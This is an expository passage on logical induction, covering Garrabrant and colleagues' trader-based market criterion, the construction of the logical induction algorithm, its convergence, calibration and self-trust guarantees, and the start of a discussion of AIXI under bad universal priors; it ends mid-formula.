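The algorithm that passes the general test estimates a sentence's probability from the frequency of truth among similar sentences. The hard part is choosing the right reference class, the set of sentences that count as similar.

For each candidate probability P, the algorithm considers pairs of short programs X and Y that both accept the sentence in question. X proposes a reference class, and Y tries to find a part of it where P is wrong. Let Q be the number of sentences accepted by both programs that the algorithm has had time to settle, and let F be the share of these that are true. The score of the pair is the larger of K(X) and

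|F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)).

The value of this expression for a wrong candidate grows as evidence accumulates. If the candidate is 0.5 and the observed frequency stays at 0.3, the expression without K(Y) is about 3 for 400 settled sentences and 26 for 40,000. For each candidate and each Y, the algorithm finds the X that gives the expression its lowest value. It then takes the highest of these values over all Y, and outputs the candidate for which this maximum is lowest.

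To see why this works, let Z be a program that recognises an irreducible pattern with probability p. A candidate close to p gets a low score because Z can serve as X, and no Y can select a part of the pattern with a very different frequency. A candidate far from p eventually gets a high score because Z can also serve as Y. Every short X then selects some part of the pattern, where the frequency is close to p and therefore far from the candidate. The algorithm's output must therefore tend to p.

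The algorithm runs in time at most proportional to T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N), where T(N) is the time limit for recognising sentence N. It also avoids the fault in Garrabrant's earlier method, which favored programs for staying consistent with their own guesses.

### Frequencies without logic, and logic without frequencies

The Benford algorithm gives each sentence a single probability, within a time that depends on the sentence's place in the list. Garrabrant and colleagues did not try to make these probabilities satisfy the axioms of probability as computing time increases. Outside the irreducible patterns, the algorithm does not ensure that the probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1.

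*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) started from the logical relations. Inductive coherence, which the previous section called uniform coherence, requires the probabilities of three sentences to add up to 1 in the limit if it is provable that exactly one of them is true.

The same then holds for any number of alternatives. Suppose exactly one of A, B, C and D is true. In the limit,

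P(A) + P(B) + P(C or D) = 1,
P(C) + P(D) + P(neither C nor D) = 1,
P(C or D) + P(neither C nor D) = 1.

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D) = 1. Repeating the argument shows that the probabilities of ten alternatives, such as the possible values of a digit of pi, sum to 1. But they need not be equal, since the sum is also 1 if the value 7 gets 91% and each of the others gets 1%.

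In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear how to reconcile their framework with the Benford work. The Benford algorithm chooses a separate reference class for each sentence, while their modified Demski prior builds whole theories and soon rejects any program that guesses digits at random. Logical induction replaces reference classes and theories with traders, which can bet on a frequency or a logical relation without betting on any other sentences.

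### Theorems, prices and plausible worlds

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues weakened the Dutch book argument's demand that no bookmaker can be sure of winning. In their version, the bettor fails only if a bookmaker with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

The first part of the definition is a deductive process, a program that supplies proved sentences. On each day n it outputs a finite set of sentences Dₙ, and it never withdraws any. For example, Dₙ may contain all theorems of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Another example would be a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs.

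The second part is the market, which on each day n gives every sentence A a price Pₙ(A), a rational number from 0 to 1. A share of A is worth one dollar if A is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 expresses a probability of 75%. The prices must be computable. In the algorithm described below, only finitely many sentences have a price above 0 on any given day, so we can picture the market as a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a new column each day. This layout separates what a reasoner believes today from what it could work out with more time. For example, most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but have to count before they can say the same of a long sum of ones.

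Since many sentences remain open for a long time, we also need a way to value shares before anyone knows whether they will pay. Garrabrant and colleagues use worlds for this. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and it is plausible on day n if it satisfies two conditions:

- It makes every sentence in Dₙ true.
- It respects "and", "or" and "not". For example, it makes "A and B" true exactly when it makes both A and B true.

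If the deductive process releases "A or B", all worlds in which both are false are no longer plausible. A plausible world may still contain contradictions that the released theorems don't yet reveal. For instance, "every number has F" may be true in it and "7 has F" false until the process releases a theorem that connects the two sentences. A program can check whether given truth values for finitely many sentences fit some plausible world. In the example with PA, the worlds that remain plausible forever are exactly the completions of PA.

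### Traders

A trader provides a trading strategy for each day. The strategy lists sentences and gives a formula for how many shares of each to buy, where a negative number means selling. The formulas can combine rational numbers and any prices up to and including the current day's, using addition, multiplication, the maximum of two values, and the function 1/max(1, x), which allows division without dividing by zero. These operations are all continuous, so a tiny change in the prices can't cause a sudden jump in the orders.

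A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy consists of formulas that take market prices as inputs, and the program doesn't have to calculate those prices. Computing the prices can therefore take far longer than computing the strategy of any such trader.

One simple trader compares the prices of A and "not not A". It buys a number of shares of the cheaper sentence equal to the difference in price, and sells the same number of shares of the other. If A costs $0.40 and "not not A" costs $0.60, it buys 0.2 shares of A for 8 cents and sells 0.2 shares of "not not A" for 12 cents. The payouts cancel out in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 4 cents.

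Other trades have different values in different worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.90. It also sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 0.05, and one share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 0.98. It pays 3.60 − 0.15 − 0.98 = 2.47 dollars in total. The result depends on the world:

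| "1 + 1 = 2" | Goldbach's conjecture | Value of the shares | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 3.00 | +0.53 |
| true | false | 4.00 | +1.53 |
| false | true | −4.00 | −6.47 |
| false | false | −3.00 | −5.47 |

Until the deductive process settles any of these sentences, all four rows are plausible. Once it releases "1 + 1 = 2", only the first two remain, and the trader is at least 53 cents ahead whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true.

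### The criterion

Let Tᵢ be the trade that a trader makes on day i, including the cash it pays or receives. To judge the trader, we collect the values

W(T₁ + T₂ + ... + Tₙ)

for every day n and every world W that is plausible on day n. The trader exploits the market if this set of values is bounded below but not bounded above. In other words, there is a fixed amount that the trader's losses never exceed in any plausible world, but no such limit on its gains. The logical induction criterion is then:

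*A market satisfies the criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process.*

A market that satisfies the criterion is a logical inductor over the deductive process.

A trader can exploit a market even if none of the trader's shares ever pays out. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but settles neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 0.20 and ten shares of B at 0.30, spending five dollars. After the deductive process releases "A or B", at least ten of the shares are worth a dollar each in every plausible world, so the trader is at least five dollars ahead. If the market keeps offering these prices, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

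The criterion rules out only mistakes that a fast program can exploit for unlimited profit. A market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 for a million days and then corrects itself may still be a logical inductor.

In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) presents logical induction as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. He suggests that, before anyone has found a proof either way, a program could use it to estimate whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate.

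### A trader that buys underpriced theorems

Suppose a fast program prints a new sentence every day, and the deductive process releases each one ten days later. The market prices each sentence at 0.60 on the day it appears. A trader can profit from this by buying

min(1, max(0, 9 − 10p))

shares of the day's new sentence, where p is its price. This means one share at any price up to 0.80, half a share at 0.85, and none at 0.90 or above.

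At a price of 0.60, the trader buys one share a day and eventually gains 40 cents on each. Until the sentence is released, however, it is false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the share has lost 60 cents. At most ten shares are unsettled at any time.

| Day | Value in the worst plausible world | Value in the best plausible world |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3 | 2 |
| 10 | −6 | 4 |
| 25 | 0 | 10 |
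| 100 | 30 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 390 | 400 |

The trader's net loss never exceeds six dollars, and its gains have no upper limit, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep the price at 0.60.

The fixed ten-day delay limits the trader's possible loss. If the sentence from day n were instead released on day 2ⁿ, the number of unsettled shares would keep growing, and so would the possible loss. The trader would then no longer exploit the market, even though every share would eventually pay. To limit the risk, it could buy one share at a time, waiting for the deductive process to release the sentence it has bet on before buying another. Its losses would never exceed 60 cents, and it would still gain 40 cents on each of infinitely many shares, though it might wait a very long time between purchases.

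This more patient trader also restricts prices above 0.60. If new sentences cost 0.89 or less on infinitely many days, it buys at least a tenth of a share infinitely often and gains at least 11 cents per share. A logical inductor can therefore set such prices on only finitely many days. A trader that keeps buying at prices closer to 1 forces the prices closer to 1.

### Why trades must be continuous

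The trader above reduces its purchases gradually between 0.80 and 0.90 instead of stopping suddenly at some price. Every trader must adjust its orders gradually in this way. Otherwise, suitable prices could be impossible to find, because the prices must account for the traders' orders, which depend on the prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sentence χ, defined as "the price of χ is below 0.50". (A sentence can refer to itself by a trick similar to the one for programs.) A trader without the restriction could buy a share of χ whenever the price is below 0.50 and sell one otherwise. At a price of 0.40, χ is true, and the trader gains 60 cents by buying. At 0.70, χ is false, and the trader gains 70 cents by selling. The trader gains at least 50 cents at every possible price, so no market could withstand a trader that did this every day with a new sentence of the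 same kind.

A continuous strategy must pass through zero to switch from buying to selling. For example, a trader may buy one share at prices up to 0.49, sell one at prices of 0.51 or higher, and change its order evenly in between. At exactly 0.50 it doesn't trade, so it makes no money even though the sentence is false at that price. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely traders can see the prices.

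### Finding prices at which one trader gains nothing

The logical induction algorithm (LIA) has three parts. The market maker sets prices against a single trader, the budgeter limits a trader's losses, and the trading firm combines all efficiently computable traders into one.

The market maker is given the trader's formulas for the day and looks for prices at which the resulting orders can't make a profit. One way to adjust prices is to add to each sentence's current price the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, then replace any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Adding shares to prices makes no economic sense, but it raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell.

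If the trader deals in k sentences, their prices correspond to a point in a k-dimensional cube, and the adjustment moves each point of the cube to another point of the cube. Because the trader's formulas are continuous, so is the adjustment. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that every continuous function from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is. At such a fixed point, there are only three possibilities for each sentence:

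- The trader neither buys nor sells it.
- The trader buys it at a price of 1.
- The trader sells it at a price of 0.

None of these can yield a profit in any world. For the trader that buys theorems, the adjustment raises a price of 0.60 to 1.60 and a price of 0.85 to 1.35, and we cut both down to 1. All prices from 0.90 to 1 are fixed points, because the trader buys nothing there.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but doesn't provide a method for finding it, and the exact prices may be irrational. The market maker therefore searches through all lists of rational prices until it finds one that limits the trader's gain on day n to at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. To check a list, it only needs to consider the possible truth values of the k sentences. By continuity, rational prices close enough to the fixed point meet the condition, so the search always ends. Over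 all days, the trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar, so it can't exploit the market.

### Combining all traders into one

The market maker deals with only one trader, but the criterion covers all efficiently computable traders. No program can determine in general which programs always finish in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues list all pairs of a program and a polynomial instead of listing these traders directly. If the program does not produce a valid strategy for day n within the number of steps the polynomial allows, the trader makes no trade that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list.

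Before adding up the trades, we also have to limit each trader's losses, since a trader with unlimited losses could cancel out the profits of a successful one. The budgeter does this by giving a trader a budget of b dollars and shrinking any trade that could lose more than the trader has left in some plausible world. Suppose the budget is five dollars, and the trader has already lost three in one plausible world. If today's trade could lose four more dollars in that world, the budgeter cuts the trade in half, or further if another plausible world requires it. A trader that has used up its budget in some plausible world can't trade again. The budgeter doesn't change the trades of a trader that never comes close to losing b dollars.

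We don't know how large a budget a successful trader needs, so the trading firm includes a version of every trader for every whole-dollar budget. The k-th trader on the list joins on day k, and its version with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). A program can calculate the weighted sum of their trades even though it includes infinitely many budgets. On any given day, there is a computable limit to how much the traders could have lost, and all versions of a trader with budgets above this limit make the same trades.

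The weights ensure that the firm never loses more than two dollars. If any trader exploits the market, so does the firm. For example, the trader that bought a theorem every day never lost more than six dollars, so a budget of seven leaves its trades unchanged. If that trader is third on the list, its version with a seven-dollar budget has weight 2^(−10), or 1/1024. When this version is a million dollars ahead in some plausible world, it contributes about 977 dollars to the firm. Even if all the others lose their entire budgets, the firm is about 975 dollars ahead.

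LIA runs the trading firm against the market maker. On day n, the firm uses past prices to compute its combined strategy before the new prices are set. The market maker then finds prices at which this strategy gains at most 2^(−n) dollars, so the firm's total gain stays below one dollar in every world. If an efficiently computable trader exploited these prices, the firm's gains would be unlimited. No such trader can therefore exist, and LIA is a logical inductor. The construction works for any deductive process.

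The market maker doesn't take the theorems as input, so they affect the prices only through the traders' strategies and budgets. If a trader keeps selling shares of a theorem after its release, it loses money on these sales in every plausible world and eventually runs out. A trader that buys the same shares can't lose money on them in any plausible world, so the budgeter doesn't stop it, and its orders keep pushing the price up.

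### Running time

Garrabrant and colleagues don't claim a particular running time for LIA. They call it "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the rational prices. They aimed for clear definitions and proofs rather than speed, and describe the result as theoretically interesting but impractical. The market maker is extremely slow because it uses brute force. If the firm trades in 100 unrelated sentences, checking a single list of prices may require going through 2^100 (more than 10^30) combinations of truth values.

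The polynomial time limit applies to the traders, not the market. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the theory, that this limit isn't crucial to the definition. One could admit only traders that need at most about n² steps on day n. Faster algorithms could then compute the prices, but the prices would have to withstand fewer strategies and would therefore reflect fewer patterns. Polynomial time is convenient mainly because combining a few polynomial-time programs gives another polynomial-time program.

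A logical inductor's price for a theorem of PA approaches 1, but no implementation, however fast, has a computable bound on how long this takes. Suppose we could compute, for every sentence A and every margin ε, a day after which the price of A stays above 1 − ε if A is a theorem. We could then determine whether A is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof of A and the other for a margin ε and a day after the computed one on which the price is at or below 1 − ε. If A is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If A isn't a theorem, its price tends to a limit below 1, as the next section explains, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide for every sentence whether PA proves it, so no such bound can be computable.

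## What logical inductors guarantee, compared with universal induction

The logical induction criterion requires only that no fast trader can make unlimited gains with limited losses. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. They designed the criterion to secure two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten others follow. Most of the proofs show that if a market lacked the property, some trader could exploit it. Unless stated otherwise, the results below assume that PA is consistent and that the deductive process eventually reveals all its theorems.

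### Prices converge to coherent probabilities

Suppose the price of a sentence A falls below 0.40 and rises above 0.60 infinitely often. A trader can buy one share below 0.40, sell it above 0.60, and repeat, earning at least 20 cents each round without having to predict the price. Since it never holds more than one share, it never risks more than about 40 cents. A trader that bought ten times as many shares each round would also profit every round, but its possible losses would have no limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

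The price of every sentence A therefore converges to a limit, which we write P∞(A). Convergence holds for any deductive process, so unlike the manipulator in Demski's argument, someone who picks the order of the theorems by a computable rule can't keep a price moving forever.

The limits are also coherent. If a theorem's price tended to 0.90, a trader could wait for the deductive process to release the theorem and then buy a share every day, gaining about 10 cents each time without risk. Or suppose PA proves that A and B are not both true, and the prices of A, B and "A or B" tend to 0.30, 0.30 and 0.50. Each day, a trader can buy a share of "A or B" and sell a share each of A and B. Once the process has revealed that A and B exclude each other, the payouts cancel in every plausible world, and the trader keeps about 10 cents from each day's trades.

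Demski's prior also has a computable approximation with a coherent limit. What distinguishes logical inductors is how they behave before the limit.

### Theorems that nobody has proved yet

If a fast program lists theorems A₁, A₂, and so on, then

Pₙ(Aₙ) → 1.

The proof uses the patient trader from the previous section, which buys one underpriced theorem at a time. A fast trader may not be able to keep up with the deductive process, but it can check old results for a limited number of steps each day. It then learns late that a share has paid, which delays its next purchase but doesn't reduce its profit.

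Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA can't prove that it always does. For each particular n, PA can still prove "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" by running the program. These sentences are quick to write down, so a logical inductor gives the n-th one a probability near 1 by day n for all large enough n, even if the run takes longer than the age of the universe. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy, after verifying enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's claims, learned to trust new ones, which Ramanujan often stated without proof.

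The inductor's probabilities for the three outputs add up to 1 in the limit, even if it has not determined which output is correct. If the sum were below 0.95 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy one share of each on those days and collect a dollar for less than 95 cents. The same reasoning covers any linear relation that a fast program can generate. For example, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the sum of the seven prices tends to 3, even if nobody knows which three are true.

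### Frequencies where logic gives no answer

Suppose a fast program lists sentences A₁, A₂, … that PA can settle, such as "digit number f(n) of pi is a 7", where f grows extremely fast. Informally, the list is pseudorandom if no fast method can pick out the true sentences. To make this precise, we give each sentence a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to infinity. A fast program writes the formula for each weight, and the formula may depend continuously on the market prices so far. The list is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted share of true sentences tends to p for every such weighting. The logical inductor's price for Aₙ on day n, Pₙ(Aₙ), then tends to p.

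To see why, let p be 0.10 and suppose the price is 0.05 or less on infinitely many days. A trader buys a share on such days, but never holds more than one unsettled share at a time. Its purchases are a weighting of the permitted kind, so about 10% of its shares pay $1. After 1,000 settled purchases, it has spent at most $50 and received about $100. If the price were too high, the trader would sell instead.

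This trader rules out the lopsided assignment from the previous section, which gives 91% to the digit 7 and 1% to each other digit, even though that assignment satisfies every logical constraint. The result depends on the unproved assumption that distant digits of pi are pseudorandom in this sense. If some fast rule did predict them, 10% would be wrong, and a trader could use the rule.

### Calibration, with and without feedback

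A forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% turn out true. To measure this for a list of sentences that PA can settle, let Tᵢ be 1 if PA proves Aᵢ and 0 if PA refutes it, and let wᵢ be a weighting of the kind just described. The average bias up to day n is

Σ wᵢ · (Pᵢ(Aᵢ) − Tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

with both sums running from 1 to n. Since the weights may depend on prices, they can select the days on which the price was between 0.79 and 0.81. The theorem is that 0 is a limit point of the average bias. In other words, the bias comes as close to 0 as we like infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0. It need not converge.

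Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. The sentences in each cluster are all equivalent to the claim that a particular, very distant digit of pi is even. A reasoner who can't calculate the digit should give each sentence a probability of 0.50. If the first four clusters are false, true, false and true, the share of true sentences is 91% after 11 sentences, 9% after 111 and 91% again after 1,111. The forecasts are sensible, but their average bias swings between about −0.41 and 0.41.

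A stronger guarantee holds with feedback. If the weighting selects only sentences so far apart that a fast program can settle each one before the next is due, the average bias tends to 0. For the clusters, a refined version of the frequency theorem that considers only such widely spaced selections still gives a price near 0.50, provided that the digits are hard to predict. (With a reflective oracle, the subject of a later section, calibration is possible on every sequence.)

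Calibration alone is a weak standard. A forecaster who has given 80% to too many false claims can improve their calibration by also giving 80% to some claims that are certainly true. The theorem rules this out when the bias converges, because another weighting can select the claims that a fast program can identify as true.

### Open sentences and dominance over M

If PA neither proves nor refutes A, then P∞(A) lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of such a sentence tended to 0. A trader with one dollar could buy a share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, eventually owning any number of shares for less than a dollar in total. Since PA never refutes A, some plausible world always makes A true, and in that world the trader's gains grow without limit, even if no share ever pays out.

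A stronger theorem covers infinite sets of axioms. If a program can list a set of sentences that is consistent with PA, then there is some ε > 0 such that, for every n, P∞ gives the conjunction of the first n sentences probability at least ε. Giving each sentence positive probability would not guarantee this. If each of the infinitely many axioms of set theory had probability 1/2 independently of the others, all of them together would have probability 0.

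Simple sentences also keep more of their probability. Let κ(A) be the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a universal machine print A. There is a constant C > 0 such that

If PA does not refute A, then P∞(A) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(A)), and if PA does not prove A, then P∞(A) ≤ 1 − C · 2^(−κ(A)).

To compare P∞ with M, we add symbols b₁, b₂, and so on to the language, each standing for a claim about which the axioms are silent. A string of bits then corresponds to a sentence. For example, 011 corresponds to "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃". Let P∞(x) be the limiting probability of the sentence for x. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for some constant C > 0,

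P∞(x) ≥ C · M(x) for every finite string x.

So P∞ dominates M, and its total log loss on any string exceeds M's by at most log₂(1/C) bits. Its loss, like M's, therefore exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant. Unlike M, P∞ is a true probability measure, so it loses no probability as the string grows.

M does not dominate P∞ in return, because of its failure on PA. Let bₙ stand for "sentence n is true". A program can list the claims "bₙ" for every theorem n and "not bₙ" for every sentence n that PA refutes. These claims are consistent, so P∞ gives positive probability to all of them holding together. M gives probability zero to the set of sequences that satisfy them. If M dominated P∞, M(x) would be at least a fixed fraction of P∞(x) for every x, so M would give this set positive probability too.

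P∞ is still not the best of all predictors, because it is limit computable and no limit-computable measure dominates all the others (see the background section).

### Why the limit can do what M cannot

The proof that M gives completions of PA probability zero used a series of programs. Each one tracks M's weight as it accumulates on two groups of strings, then outputs a bit that rules out the heavier group. This works because approximations of M never decrease, so weight already counted on the ruled-out group cannot move to the other one.

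In a logical inductor, when such a program outputs its bit, the deductive process eventually reveals the result, traders sell the sentences that the result refutes, and the probability moves to the surviving group. A program that watches the prices therefore isn't guaranteed to destroy any probability. Prices can rise and fall many times before they settle, so P∞ is limit computable but not approximable from below, and the proof doesn't apply to it.

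This also lets a logical inductor learn arithmetic by conditioning, which M is not guaranteed to do. If we take a logical inductor over pure logic and condition its prices for day n on the first n axioms of PA, the result is a logical inductor over PA. The conditional probability of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, capped at 1. The cap is necessary because early prices may be badly wrong, and "A and B" may be priced higher than B. For example, if "A and B" is priced at 0.12 and B at 0.01, the ratio is 12.

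### Earning on one pattern and ignoring the rest

Another difference is that a Bayesian mixture scores each hypothesis on everything it predicts, while a trader earns money only on the sentences it trades. On a sequence of zeros, the earlier mixture of "even bits are 0, odd bits are random" and "odd bits are 0, even bits are random" forever gives each even bit a 2/3 probability of being 0. In a market with the same price, a trader could buy "this bit is 0" before every even bit and gain 33 cents each time, without predicting the odd bits.

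For the same reason, a successful trader can't permanently spoil the forecasts outside its specialty. A trader can behave like Garrabrant's harmful hypothesis, using its profits on odd bits to misprice the even bits. But every such mistake makes money for a trader that knows only the even bits, and if the mistakes never stopped, that trader's gains would be unlimited. In the discussion under cousin_it's post, Garrabrant noted that this protection survives adding many uncomputable hypotheses to the market, whereas adding one can ruin a Bayesian mixture.

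This matters more for logic than for ordinary sequence prediction. No computable hypothesis predicts all of arithmetic correctly, so induction can't rely on eventually finding one that does. Many traders can each contribute a partial rule, such as "A and 'not not A' should have the same price", and the prices have to satisfy them all. Kosoy added that we shouldn't read the traders' starting weights as a prior, because understanding a single environment may take several traders together. When cousin_it asked for a simple description of where logical induction departs from Bayesian reasoning, Garrabrant didn't have one.

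### General laws remain uncertain

Logical inductors do not satisfy the Gaifman condition, as Con(PA) shows. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" tends to 1. But PA proves neither Con(PA) nor its negation, so P∞(Con(PA)) is strictly below 1, even though each instance of Con(PA) has limiting probability 1.

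Similarly, suppose a program never halts, but PA can't prove this. The probability that it halts at some point never falls to 0, but the probability that it halts within f(n) steps tends to 0 as n grows, which is as good as certainty for anyone who wants to know what will happen in a finite time.

Assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction would achieve much of this. A logical inductor does better when a fast program lists inconsistent theories. By day n, the inductor assigns a probability near 1 to the n-th theory being inconsistent, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to find.

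No change to the algorithm could make it satisfy the Gaifman condition. As an earlier section showed, coherence and this condition together determine every arithmetical truth, and no computable process converges to the set of those truths. Garrabrant and colleagues also cite a 2013 result by Will Sawin and Demski that even a very weak form of coherence, combined with the Gaifman condition and non-dogmatism, rules out computable approximation. They give up the Gaifman condition and keep computable approximation, which seems the right choice for a theory of limited reasoners, although it leaves unexplained how universal laws are confirmed.

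### Probabilities of its own probabilities

PA can describe the market's own algorithm, so some sentences of PA are about the market's prices. If a fast program lists sentences of the form "the price of Aₙ on day n is between 0.6 and 0.7", a logical inductor gives them probabilities near 1 when they are true and near 0 when they are false, except when the price is very close to 0.6 or 0.7.

The exception prevents a paradox. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.80", a variant of χ from the previous section. Traders buy χₙ when its price is below 0.80 and sell it when the price is above, so the prices tend to 0.80. The prices end up so close to 0.80 that no fast trader can profit by predicting which side they will fall on. The calibration theorem then implies that the share of true sentences among the χₙ has a limit point at 80%.

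To compare today's prices with future ones, we need to define expected value. For an unknown number X between 0 and 1, we can approximate it by averaging the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 2/4" and "X > 3/4". If these are 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.2, the expected value is 0.7. On day n we use n equally spaced thresholds instead of four. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the difference between today's price for Aₙ and today's expected value of its price on a later day f(n) approaches zero as n grows. Once this difference is small, a logical inductor won't price a sentence at 0.60 when its expected value for next month's price is 0.90.

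A logical inductor also has a self-trust property. Roughly, given that its later price for A will exceed 0.95, its present probability for A is at least 0.95, even if its present unconditional probability for A is low. This resembles the condition that Demski proposed in place of updating by Bayes' rule. The theorem uses only slightly blurred conditions on the later price, because the exact version would be false. For example, let A be "the inductor's later price for A is below 0.50". Given that the later price is exactly 0.50, A is false, and its probability should be near 0. Given only that the price is extremely close to 0.50, the probability of A is about 0.50.

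### Guarantees without deadlines

All these results concern what happens eventually. A guarantee about what happens "by day n" holds only for sufficiently large n, and the results don't specify how large. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the convergence bounds as poor, and the previous section showed that no computable bound can cover all theorems.

The criterion also guarantees nothing about any finite period. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to 0, the result is still a logical inductor, because the market can lose only a finite amount in one day. The same is true if we ruin the prices on the first billion days. Therefore, no finite record of prices can show whether a market meets the criterion.

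M's early forecasts can also be arbitrarily bad, but its total error is bounded. For a 100-bit program, for example, its squared errors sum to at most about 35.

We can derive a comparable limit for LIA from the previous section, but it is far worse. The trading firm never gains more than one dollar, and it never loses more than two on its other traders. The k-th trader with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b), so that trader can never be more than 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars ahead. If the patient buyer of theorems is third on the list and has a budget of one dollar, its gains stay below $48. It gains 40 cents each time it buys a theorem at 0.60 and the theorem pays out, so this can happen at most 120 times. But a list that goes through programs in order of length reaches a typical 100-bit program only after about 2^100 others, and the bound then has more than 10^29 digits. The bound also applies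 to the number of purchases rather than days, and the trader may wait a very long time between two purchases while the market misprices everything that appears in the meantime.

Logical induction, like M, is usually defended as a standard for judging practical methods rather than as a practical method itself. Garrabrant and colleagues point to ensemble methods in statistics, which combine many predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones, as a practical counterpart of Solomonoff's idea, and they hope logical induction will have one too. The hope is reasonable, but it is hard to judge anything by a standard that no finite performance can violate. The specific algorithm and its proofs are more informative than the criterion.

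### The limit does not meet the criterion

A market that announced the final prices, P∞, on the first day and never changed them would not be computable, which already disqualifies it as a logical inductor. More surprisingly, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor found that it would also be exploitable, and that no constant assignment of probabilities can be a logical inductor.

For PA, we can show this with one trader. On day n it looks at the first n sentences in a fixed list and buys

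max(0, 1 − n · 2ⁿ · p)

shares of each, where p is the price. It buys only at prices below 1/(n · 2ⁿ), so it spends less than 2^(−n) dollars on day n and less than one dollar in total. It never sells, so it can't lose more than that.

P∞ prices every sentence that PA refutes at 0 from the start, so if PA refutes the j-th sentence, the trader gets a free share of it every day from day j on. Until the deductive process reveals the refutation, some plausible world makes the sentence true, and in that world each share is worth a dollar. If the refutation comes 5,000 days after day j, the trader is at some point at least $4,999 ahead in a plausible world. These delays have no upper limit. If none exceeded 1,000 days, for example, a program could decide whether PA refutes the j-th sentence by running the deductive process until day j + 1,000, but no program can decide this for every sentence. The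 trader's gains are therefore unlimited, and it exploits the market. The same argument shows that no constant market is a logical inductor, because a constant logical inductor would have to be coherent and would therefore also price all refutable sentences at 0.

The trader never collects any of this money, because its free shares have value only in worlds that PA excludes. A market can therefore fail the criterion because its prices reflect more than the deductive process has revealed. A computable logical inductor avoids this by lowering the price of a dubious sentence gradually and keeping it slightly above 0 until the deductive process refutes the sentence.

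One reply is that this objection hardly matters for an algorithm that has to work with any deductive process, because such an algorithm doesn't know which theorems are coming and so can't start with the final prices. Unpublished work on a weaker criterion that allows constant prices suggests that a method that satisfies either criterion for every deductive process also satisfies the other, but without a published proof this remains a conjecture. The reply makes the objection less important in practice, but it doesn't show that being exploitable always means having worse beliefs.

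## Choosing with a logical inductor: actions that are never taken

A logical inductor supplies probabilities, but an agent also needs a rule for choosing actions. For universal induction over sequences, Hutter's AIXI provides such a rule, which treats each action as an input that the agent can set freely. When an agent reasons about its own program, its action is instead the output of a computation, and the inductor assigns probabilities to claims about that output as it does to any other sentence. If such an agent expects an action to go badly, it doesn't take the action and never finds out whether the expectation was right. AIXI has this problem under some priors, and an agent with a logical inductor can have it even when PA proves what every action leads to.

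### AIXI and its free inputs

AIXI and its environment take turns. At step t the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis ν takes the actions as inputs and gives probabilities for the percepts. AIXI mixes all the lower semicomputable hypotheses of this kind:

M_env(e₁...eₜ ‖ a₁...aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁...eₜ ‖ a₁...aₜ).

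The double bar separates the percepts from the given actions, and every weight w(ν) is positive, for example 2^(−K(ν)). A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected total reward under M_env. Later rewards count for less, and we scale the total to lie between 0 and 1.

M_env assigns no probabilities to the actions themselves. AIXI evaluates an action by entering it into the formula and calculating the expected reward, so it can evaluate even actions it will certainly not take. But the expected rewards for those actions may be wrong, because M_env need not learn the consequences of actions that AIXI doesn't take. For the actions AIXI does take, M_env learns to predict the consequences with a small total error, as M does for sequences.

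### Priors that prevent learning

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed universal priors under which AIXI never tests better alternatives. Take any computable policy π, such as "always pull the left lever". Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like M_env as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. For a small number ε, the new mixture is

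½ · ν + (ε/2) · M_env.

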